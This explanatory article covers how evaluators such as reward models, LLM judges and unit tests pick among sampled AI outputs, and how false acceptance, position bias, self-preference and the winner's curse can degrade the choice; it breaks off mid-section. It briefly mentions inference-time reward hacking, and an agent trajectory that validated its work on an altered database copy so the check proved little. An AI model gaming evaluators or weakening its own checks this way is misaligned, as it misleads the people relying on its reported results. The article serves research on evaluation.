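# How evaluators choose among sampled AI outputs, and why their errors can compound over many turns

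## What does an evaluator do when a model produces several candidates?

A large language model can answer the same request in many different ways, so developers have it answer several times and keep the best answer. The model that writes the answers is called the generator, and each answer is a candidate. The evaluator determines which candidate is best. It may be a second language model, a model trained only to give scores, or an ordinary program such as a set of software tests.

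When a system answers a single question, an evaluator's mistaken choice spoils only that answer. But an agent, a model that carries out a long task by repeatedly acting and seeing the result, may rely on an evaluator at every turn. Each turn then adds another chance of a mistaken choice, and the error rate per choice may also rise as the task goes on.

### Sampling, evaluating and keeping one

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and everything written so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of these token probabilities. A finished response is therefore a random draw from a distribution that depends on the request. A setting called temperature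 controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs produce nearly the same text. At a positive temperature, it sometimes picks less likely tokens. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a small difference near the start can lead two runs on the same maths problem to use different methods and reach different answers.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest method, which is to draw many independent candidates from a model at a positive temperature and have an evaluator suited to the field pick the final answer. When the evaluator rates n candidates and the system keeps the highest-rated one, this is called best-of-n. Tree search applies the same process to unfinished answers. It extends several of them a little, evaluates them, and spends more computation on the promising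 ones.

Choosing among candidates doesn't change the model that generates them. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that this differs from training, where a score changes the model's parameters and so its behaviour on later requests. In search, the score guides work on one problem and has no effect afterwards. Any improvement has to come from having more candidates and choosing well among them.

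### Kinds of evaluator

When a program can check the candidates, it is usually the most dependable evaluator. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in the programming language Lean, whose proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Unit tests check software by running code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. They are a weaker check because they can miss faults that those inputs do not trigger.

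Most requests come with no such program, so developers often train a reward model instead, which scores a candidate's quality or its chance of being correct. According to Liu and colleagues, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score for the request and response together. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer. Brown and colleagues used one named ArmoRM-Llama3-8B to choose among solutions to maths problems.

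A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so a false line in the middle of a derivation can lower the score even when the ending looks plausible. According to Wei and colleagues, the search system AlphaLLM uses a weighted sum of step scores like these, a score for the outcome, and an estimate of how the work will turn out.

A value model makes that last estimate by rating the chance that unfinished work will end in success. Its score can differ sharply from a process reward model's. If half a proof contains no errors but leads nowhere, the process reward model should score its steps highly, while the value model should give it a low score. ReST-MCTS\*, another search system, applies a value function to all the reasoning so far.

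A judge is a general language model that a developer has prompted or fine-tuned to evaluate candidates, often with written reasons. It may grade them one at a time or compare them. In the search method MCTSr, the same model writes the solutions and scores them. This removes the need for a separate evaluator, but a model that writes a false statement may well rate it as true when judging.

### Coverage and the selection gap

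No evaluator can keep a correct answer that the generator never produced. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate is correct, and it sets the ceiling for any method of selection. In coding research the usual name is pass@k, where k is the number of candidates. To estimate it for one task, Brown and colleagues generate a larger number of samples, N, count the correct ones, c, and compute

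1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the N are all wrong. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, it is 56/252, so the estimate for that task is about 78%. The average over all tasks gives the coverage.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. The model solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure is coverage, so a user who ran the model four times would get that result only with a way of telling which attempt had succeeded. Failures also cluster on certain tasks. If every task had the same 88% chance of success, four independent attempts would leave about one task in 5,000 unsolved, but the model left about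 one in 125.

Suppose a generator produces five candidates for each of 100 tasks. On 80 tasks exactly one candidate is correct, and on the other 20 all five are wrong. Coverage is 80%, but the number of tasks solved depends on selection. A system that picks at random finds the correct candidate one time in five on those 80 tasks, so it solves 16 on average, the same as the generator would with a single attempt per task. A system with a perfect evaluator solves all 80.

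An evaluator might approve 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. The system then chooses at random among the approved candidates, or among all five if the evaluator approves none. This solves about 49 tasks, three times as many as random choice, but still misses many because each correct candidate appears with four wrong ones, and the evaluator has a 59% chance of approving at least one of those four. It also approves at least one candidate on about 13 of the 20 tasks with no correct candidate. In all, the system returns about 42 false acceptances, which are wrong answers that the evaluator approved. The selection gap is the difference between 49 and 80.

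Brown and colleagues measured this gap in 2024. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, coverage on 128 maths problems rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried three ways of choosing the final answer: the most common answer, the answer that the reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The best result among the three rose from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

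Majority voting stops improving because a correct answer that turns up a few times in 10,000 samples will never be the most common one. An evaluator that scores candidates individually could in principle find it, but it also does worse when correct answers are rare. If the imperfect evaluator from the invented case scores 100 candidates and only one is correct, it will approve about 20 wrong ones, and the chance that the system ends up with the correct one falls below 5%. Extra samples raise coverage mainly on hard problems, where correct candidates are this scarce.

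To check whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions with correct final answers, from a set of easier school problems, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. At least on those problems, then, an evaluator could have used the reasoning to identify correct answers, but the reward model of the time largely failed to do so.

Results were better when the evaluator was a program. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each, and 56% with 250. But the experiment checked the fixes with the benchmark's own grading tests, which a programmer fixing a new fault does not have. Sampling also does not make up for an ability the model lacks altogether. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

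### Two forms of hallucination in an evaluator

A hallucination is a claim stated as fact without support from the evidence or the given material. People mostly use the word for generators, but an evaluator that is a language model can also hallucinate, in two opposite ways.

An evaluator can accept an invented fact. For example, it might approve a summary that says a company was founded in 1987 when the source document contains no date. The invented date then reaches the user or the next turn of an agent's work. An evaluator can also reject a sound answer for an error it doesn't contain. If a candidate correctly states that 17 × 24 = 408, the evaluator might miscalculate the product as 398 and reject the answer. Losing that candidate does little harm unless it was the only good one.

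In the invented case of 100 tasks, false acceptance does more harm than false rejection. If the evaluator never approved a wrong candidate but still rejected one correct candidate in ten, the system would solve about 74 tasks. If it never rejected a correct candidate but still approved one wrong candidate in five, the system would solve about 54. This is partly because the false acceptance rate is twice the false rejection rate, and partly because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones four to one.

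In research mathematics, wrong candidates can be convincing. For First Proof, an early 2026 challenge, 11 mathematicians set ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trial, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently gave proofs for all ten. Experts judged two of them correct. The trial does not isolate any evaluator's error rate, but the systems gave false proofs despite whatever internal checking they did.

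Models have become much stronger at mathematics since then, but some errors still go undetected. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, whose checker would reject a step with the wrong sign.

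Programs that test candidates can also reject correct ones, though this isn't hallucination, because a faulty test makes no claim about the candidate. Brown and colleagues ran the tests in CodeContests, a collection of programming problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct, and found that 35 of 122 problems had such solutions that failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem statement ruled out. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same candidate.

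### Use by frontier laboratories in 2026

OpenAI and Google both sell modes that use extra computation on a single request, and both have described these modes as involving parallel work. OpenAI described the pro version of GPT-5 as the ordinary model using parallel computation when it answers. For the later GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, its developer guide describes a standard mode and a pro mode. Pro mode does more model work on each request, takes longer, and costs more because the customer pays for all the tokens involved. The guide does not specify a number of candidates, an evaluator, or whether the final answer is one of several candidates or a new text that draws on them.

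Google discloses a little more about Deep Think, the equivalent mode of its Gemini models. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, from August 2025, describes a model that generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and may revise or combine them before answering. That goes beyond best-of-n, which keeps one candidate unchanged. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* shows that the mode was still available in 2026 and reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Deep Think ran on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an unknown part of the difference comes from the better underlying model.

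OpenAI made a fairer comparison in a genomics paper, testing three GPT-5.6 models with and without the pro setting on 129 multi-step analyses. The Decoder reported the results in *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet*. With the pro setting, Luna, the cheapest model, rose from 16.5% to 23.6%, and Terra, the middle one, from 23.3% to 28.5%. Sol, the strongest, rose from 28.7% to 31.5%, a gain of about four analyses. The paper gives no token counts for the pro runs, so people outside OpenAI can't tell how much extra computation the gains took.

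## How does an evaluator score and compare finished candidates?

When no program can check the candidates, developers usually rely on an outcome reward model, which outputs only a number, or on a judge, which usually writes an analysis before its verdict.

### Training an outcome reward model

An outcome reward model learns from finished answers with labels. For maths problems with known results, the label y is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model learns to output r, the probability that the answer is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

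loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A wrong answer that the model rates at 0.6 adds 0.92 to the loss, while one it rates at 0.99 adds 4.6, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. But the label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct, and the model learns to score such solutions highly.

Many requests, such as a request for advice, have no single correct answer. For these, developers show people two answers, ask which they prefer, and fit the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

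P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. A pair has little effect on the model if the preferred answer already leads by three points, but a large effect if it trails by three.

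The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues includes an example in which two models say who the president of South Africa is. One answers only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The human rater prefers the second answer, but the label doesn't record whether that was for its accuracy, caution or length. A reward model trained on many such pairs can learn to favour any feature that preferred answers tend to have.

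Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A Bradley–Terry score can therefore rank the candidates for one request, but a high score alone doesn't mean the best candidate is correct. A system that should sometimes reject every candidate needs another signal, such as a model trained on correctness labels.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

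Developers give a judge its instructions in a prompt. *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces one for Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. Under this prompt, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares both candidates with it and corrects any mistakes. The judge then considers whether the candidates are helpful, relevant and concise, and ends with a label for the better one or a tie.

The verdict is the last token the judge writes, so it depends on everything the judge wrote before it. If the judge first writes its own answer, it can compare the candidates with that answer. But if its answer is wrong, the judge may mark a correct candidate as wrong and accept one that makes the same error.

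If a judge gives its verdict before its critique, the critique cannot have influenced the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared this order with the reverse and found that neither order was best in every setting. When a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored medical answers from another small model, 36.3% of its scores tied if the critique came first, 40.4% if there was no critique, and 43.7% if the verdict came first. With a larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the three figures were within about one point of each other. But when GPT-OSS-20B scored medical answers from a different model, leaving out the critique roughly doubled the ties, from 34.8% to 69.4%.

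Developers can also train a judge on pairs with known preferences. *S2J* (2025) describes a method that gives the judge a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the known preference and 0 otherwise. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this gives every token in the reasoning the same credit. A judge can therefore earn full reward for a correct verdict justified with an invented fact, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the judge checked anything.

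Even so, Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluators that write critiques typically choose better in best-of-n than scoring models built on the same language model, though they take longer to run. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) measured a related advantage in the narrow task of checking whether a translation of a problem into formal logic is faithful. A verifier that gave its verdict as text scored 0.83 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.50 for an outcome reward model. But when it chose from pools of eight translations that included both good and bad ones, it succeeded only 64% of the time, compared with 58% for random choice.

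### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise formats

An evaluator can score candidates one at a time (pointwise), compare them two at a time (pairwise), or consider the whole set at once (listwise).

| Format | What the evaluator sees | Calls for n candidates | Calls for 8 | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The request and one candidate | n | 8 | Similar candidates get the same score |
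| Pairwise | The request and two candidates | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | The order of the two affects the choice |
| Listwise | The request and all candidates | 1 | 1 | The ranking follows the input order |

Running every pairwise comparison in both orders takes 56 calls for eight candidates.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much ties can matter. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and about two thirds of the pairs tied. Choosing the highest-scoring answer captured 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. The scores had looked better than this because they had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all the answers. Much of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good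 answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly in 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which improved the overall figures. But GPT-5 also chose correctly in 78.5% of the pairs where its separate scores had tied and the reference ratings differed, so direct comparison evidently captured differences that the separate scores missed.

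This advantage did not hold in a stricter test with four candidates, in which Landesberg ran every comparison and counted the tokens used. Pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. A better judge may matter more than the format. Among five judges that scored answers separately on a shared sample of 500 prompts, the share of the possible improvement they achieved ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

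Listwise evaluation takes little compute because one ranking implies the result of many comparisons. But *ListK* (2026), a study of document ranking, reports that general-purpose models are poor at it and that their rankings tend to follow the input order. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) trained models to evaluate candidates either separately or together, and found that the better approach depended on the task. On one candidate-selection test, scoring candidates separately gave 62.6% accuracy, against 41.6% for the best method that evaluated them together. On a test of choosing software functions, evaluating them together was slightly better, at 93.4% against 91.1%. Part of the gap on the first test came from the answer labels, whose probabilities can shift with a candidate's position.

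Comparisons are also limiting for an agent because a pairwise or listwise evaluator that must pick a winner will pick one even if all eight candidates are wrong. A pointwise evaluator can reject all eight, but only if its scores mean the same thing from one request to the next.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Before it writes a score, a judge assigns a probability to every possible score token. Software usually keeps only the most likely one, which creates some ties that the full probabilities would break. Suppose a judge gives one candidate a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and gives another a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 4. Both receive a 5, although their average scores are 4.6 and 4.9.

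Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a paper from July 2026, use the average. Their evaluator sees two trajectories, which are full records of an agent's work on a task, and scores each on a 20-level scale. The scale uses letters, which makes it possible to read the probability of each level. The final score of a trajectory is

R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)

Here p(v_g) is the probability of score token v_g, and φ(v_g) is that token's numerical value, so the sum over g is the average score from one evaluation. The other two sums cover K repeated evaluations and C separate criteria. In most experiments K is 8 and C is 3.

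Repeating an evaluation evens out random variation but not systematic mistakes. If the evaluator misunderstands what a command does, all eight evaluations may contain the same error. An evaluator asked one broad question may also focus on whatever is most noticeable, and the criteria address this problem. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the work meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

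To compare two trajectories, the system rescales R to between 0 and 1 and puts the difference between their scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. A lead of 0.1 counts as 0.525 of a win, and the largest possible lead counts as only 0.73. These partial wins decide a tournament that doesn't compare every pair.

The tournament begins by placing the N candidates in a random circle and comparing each with its neighbours. Each candidate appears once in first position and once in second, so a general preference for either position tends to cancel out. The k candidates with the best average results become pivots. The system then compares every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with each other. The candidate with the highest average over all its comparisons wins. The count is

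N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

With 20 candidates and four pivots, this gives 20 + 64 + 6 = 90 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. The actual number is slightly lower, between 82 and 85, because the system skips pairs it already compared in the circle. With eight repetitions and three criteria, each comparison takes 24 evaluations, so comparing all 190 pairs would take 4,560 evaluations.

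Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with 20 trajectories for each task. Single attempts succeeded 52.64% of the time. Selection with one pivot raised this to 65.83%, using 2,570 comparisons across the benchmark. More comparisons raised it only slightly further, to 67.13% with nine pivots (9,630 comparisons) and 67.42% with every pair compared (13,111 comparisons).

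Another test measured how often the evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful trajectory above a failed one for the same task. An ordinary judge that kept only the most likely score gave both trajectories the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging 16 evaluations reduced these ties to 5.5%, and probability-weighted scores never tied. Moving from the coarsest scoring to 20 levels raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Each of the three criteria alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and using all three gave 78.3%.

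In one task, breaking ties produced more correct choices but also introduced errors. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful trajectory, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. In the failed one, it ran the original query on an altered copy of the database, so the comparison proved little. Over 100 evaluations, the ordinary judge preferred the successful trajectory 12 times and tied 88 times. With ties settled at random, it would choose correctly about 56 times. The 20-level scores ranked the successful trajectory higher 77 times, but they ranked the failed one higher 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

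In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 produced five trajectories for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench V2. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and selection raised this to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks. Coverage, the share of tasks where at least one trajectory succeeded, was 92.1%, so selection closed a little over a third of the gap between single-attempt success and coverage. On about seven tasks, all five trajectories failed, and the tournament still selected one of them.

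The result on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, was more modest. The candidates came from three models with an average success rate of 76.1%. Selecting among them raised the rate to 78.2%, but always using the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, would have given 76.8%.

The method needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which the public interfaces of some leading models do not provide. To work around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the analysis, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supply the probabilities. With one evaluation per pair, this approach was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

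### Position bias

An evaluator has position bias if the order of the candidates affects its choice. The usual test is to present each pair in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this in *Reliability without Validity* with 21 evaluators on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. The share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. They had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so the figures may differ in normal use.

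A low figure on one task also does not guarantee a low figure on another. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound design for a machine-learning study and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest position effects. When it chose correctly in only one order of the two designs, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, so the order affected its choice even when it was able to find the flaw.

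Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias also varied between tasks. It was 4.1 points in the MT-Bench test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the model strongly preferred the second position when comparing summaries. Of the 908 pairs on which order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 and whichever came first both times on one.

Repeating a comparison with the candidates in the same order does not reveal position bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias, yet it almost always gave the same verdict when they repeated a comparison unchanged.

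The standard correction is to ask the judge to compare the two candidates in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests that this loses little good information. On pairs where reversing the order changed the verdict, its four judges were right 47–51% of the time, which is close to chance. On the other pairs they were right 60–69% of the time, so many errors remain even when the two verdicts agree.

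*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested order reversal, a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning together on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The combination raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Length, formatting and confidence

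Findings on whether judges favor longer answers seem contradictory at first. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two answers and a judge's choice, with a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik padded answers to about 2.8 times their original length without improving the content. The share of choices for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

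Both studies tested Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference probably comes from the tests. In ordinary pairs, a longer answer may also be better or worse, which can hide an effect of length. Soumik's pairs keep the content the same, so they are better evidence about padding, though there were only 50 of them.

Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik gave the five judges the same content as plain prose and as markdown with headings, lists and bold type. Four of them strongly preferred the markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73–97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average.

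Trained reward models have similar faults, and attempts to correct them can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on wrong, concise correct and long correct answers to school maths problems. An older model favoured longer answers. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to prevent this, but those models had the opposite bias. They more often ranked a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was long.

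Fein and colleagues also found that reward models prefer confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one. A system that selects outputs with such a model will tend to keep confident false statements, including hallucinations, and discard cautious true ones.

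Their correction changes the reward model's internal calculation. They take the list of numbers that represents an answer just before the final score, and average it separately over answers with and without a feature, such as hedging. The difference between the averages gives a direction p. They then remove the part of each new answer's representation h that lies along it:

h_new = h − (p · h)p

This reduced the biases for length, confidence and position without a significant loss of accuracy on a general test. It worked less well for flattery and for the writing styles of particular models, which no single direction captures. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also describes how correcting for one superficial feature can make a reward model rely more on another, because such features tend to occur together in the training data.

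### Preference for a judge's own family

A judge may favour text from its own model or from related ones. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers should win more often anyway. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 judgments in which four families of open models from 2024 judged one another's answers. Measuring how much more a judge supports its own family than other families doesn't separate bias from answer quality. By that measure, Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, looked heavily biased, at 16.0 points, while Yi, whose answers were the weakest, didn't look biased at all.

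They therefore kept the candidate the same and changed the judge, testing whether Qwen's answers won more often with a Qwen judge than with the others. Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points, and the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Familiarity may explain part of this preference. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

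Newer models also tend to favor answers from themselves or their own family. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the judges Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Neither hiding which model wrote each answer nor removing the scoring rubric made much difference.

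Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge that prefers its own wrong answer on a hard question might equally prefer a similar wrong answer from another model of the same ability. Its proposed test compares the two cases and counts only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference. Switching to an unrelated judge could remove favouritism, but the new judge might still make the same mistake on a hard question.

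In ordinary best-of-n, all the candidates come from one generator, so a family preference gives none of them a direct advantage. The preference matters more when the candidates come from several models, or when the evaluator must decide whether to accept an answer at all. The usual correction is to use a judge from another family or a panel drawn from several families. However, Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

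## Why can sampling more candidates make the chosen one worse?

Every evaluator except a proof checker approves some wrong answers. Sampling more candidates gives a system more chances to find a correct answer, but also more chances to find a wrong one that the evaluator rates highly. If the system returns the first candidate that passes a check, further sampling eventually stops improving its accuracy. If it returns the highest-scoring candidate, further sampling can make its answers worse than a single random sample.

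### The ceiling set by false acceptance

Suppose a system draws candidates one at a time and returns the first one that the evaluator approves. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the chance that a correct candidate passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. On each draw, the system gets a correct candidate that passes with probability pt and a wrong one that passes with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it draws again, and the rejected candidate has no effect on the next. The answer that finally passes is therefore correct with probability

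pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.2, t = 0.95 and f = 0.1, this is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%. On a harder task with p = 0.02 and the same evaluator, it is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.098), or about 16%. The formula does not include the number of draws, so drawing more candidates cannot raise either figure.

A better evaluator can raise these ceilings. As in the invented case of 100 tasks, approving fewer wrong answers helps most. Cutting f, the share of wrong answers the evaluator approves, from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the ceiling on the harder task from 16% to 66%, while approving every correct answer would raise it only to 17%.

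A system limited to n draws does slightly worse than the ceiling, because it may run out before anything passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that its success rate is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance that any one candidate passes. On the easier task s is 0.27, so five draws give 56% and ten give 67%, close to the ceiling of 70%. Drawing all n candidates and picking at random among those that pass gives the same success rate, so the system may as well stop at the first approval. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early saved 5–25% of the draws with little change in success.

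Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the ordinary unit tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which solutions were correct. In one problem, a model had to return the positive numbers in a list, but its code also converted them to integers. The ordinary tests wrongly accepted the code because they contained only integers.

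Among solutions that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, a passing solution was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Such models could not match the accuracy of that single attempt by using those tests to choose among their samples, no matter how many they drew.

Iyengar later measured a different quantity on HumanEval, the share of wrong solutions that pass (f in the formula). Across 17 models, it rose with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model's mistakes are more likely to pass, but it makes far fewer of them. Suppose every correct solution passes, a weak model is right 10% of the time with f at 1.5%, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with f at 31%. About 12% of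 the weak model's approved solutions are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

Developers should therefore measure f again whenever they change the generator. If they use a reward model, they can also adjust the passing score, which unit tests don't have. At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar adjusted the score so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as chance would give.

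Asking several judges and taking a majority vote lowers f only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one judge call with nine, picking one of eight language models at random for each call. On the maths test MATH-500, nine calls raised the approval of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the approval of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers had approval from at least six of the eight judges, so voting did not correct those mistakes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the approval of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

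A check can lower the success rate when there are few candidates. With one attempt per fault, an agent fixed 32.5% of the software faults in SWE-Bench Verified. Rejecting every fix that a language model scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

### Answers that pass only after many attempts

The formula describes one task, but a system handles many tasks of different difficulty. So an answer that passes on a late attempt is less trustworthy than one that passes on the first, even if the evaluator is equally reliable throughout.

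Stroebl and colleagues show why with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The evaluator approves every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. About 16% of the solutions approved on the first attempt are wrong. Most easy tasks get an approved solution on that attempt, so most of the remaining tasks are hard. After two rejections, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and 58% of the solutions approved on the third attempt are wrong.

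This matters most when a wrong answer does harm. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt in this model does more harm than good on average, even if computation is free. For their HumanEval measurements, Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a correct one. With that weighting, all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared did best with five attempts or fewer.

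Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern with human readers. The model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each maths problem, and a program approved those whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians with doctorates then read 300 approved solutions without knowing how many attempts each problem had taken. They rejected 28% of the solutions when the problem's first approval came on the first or second attempt, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth.

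Many of the rejected solutions probably reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, since their final answers had matched the reference. Brown and colleagues found faulty reasoning far less often, but on easier school problems. A language model would have caught few of the bad solutions. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked a separate sample of approved solutions to the problems that took longest, it rejected 12.6%, about a quarter of the human rejection rate.

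### The winner's curse

Best-of-n keeps the candidate that the evaluator scores highest, however low that score is. This candidate is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be one that the evaluator has overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse. In an auction, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to best-of-n.

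To see how much damage this does, suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error:

score = quality + error

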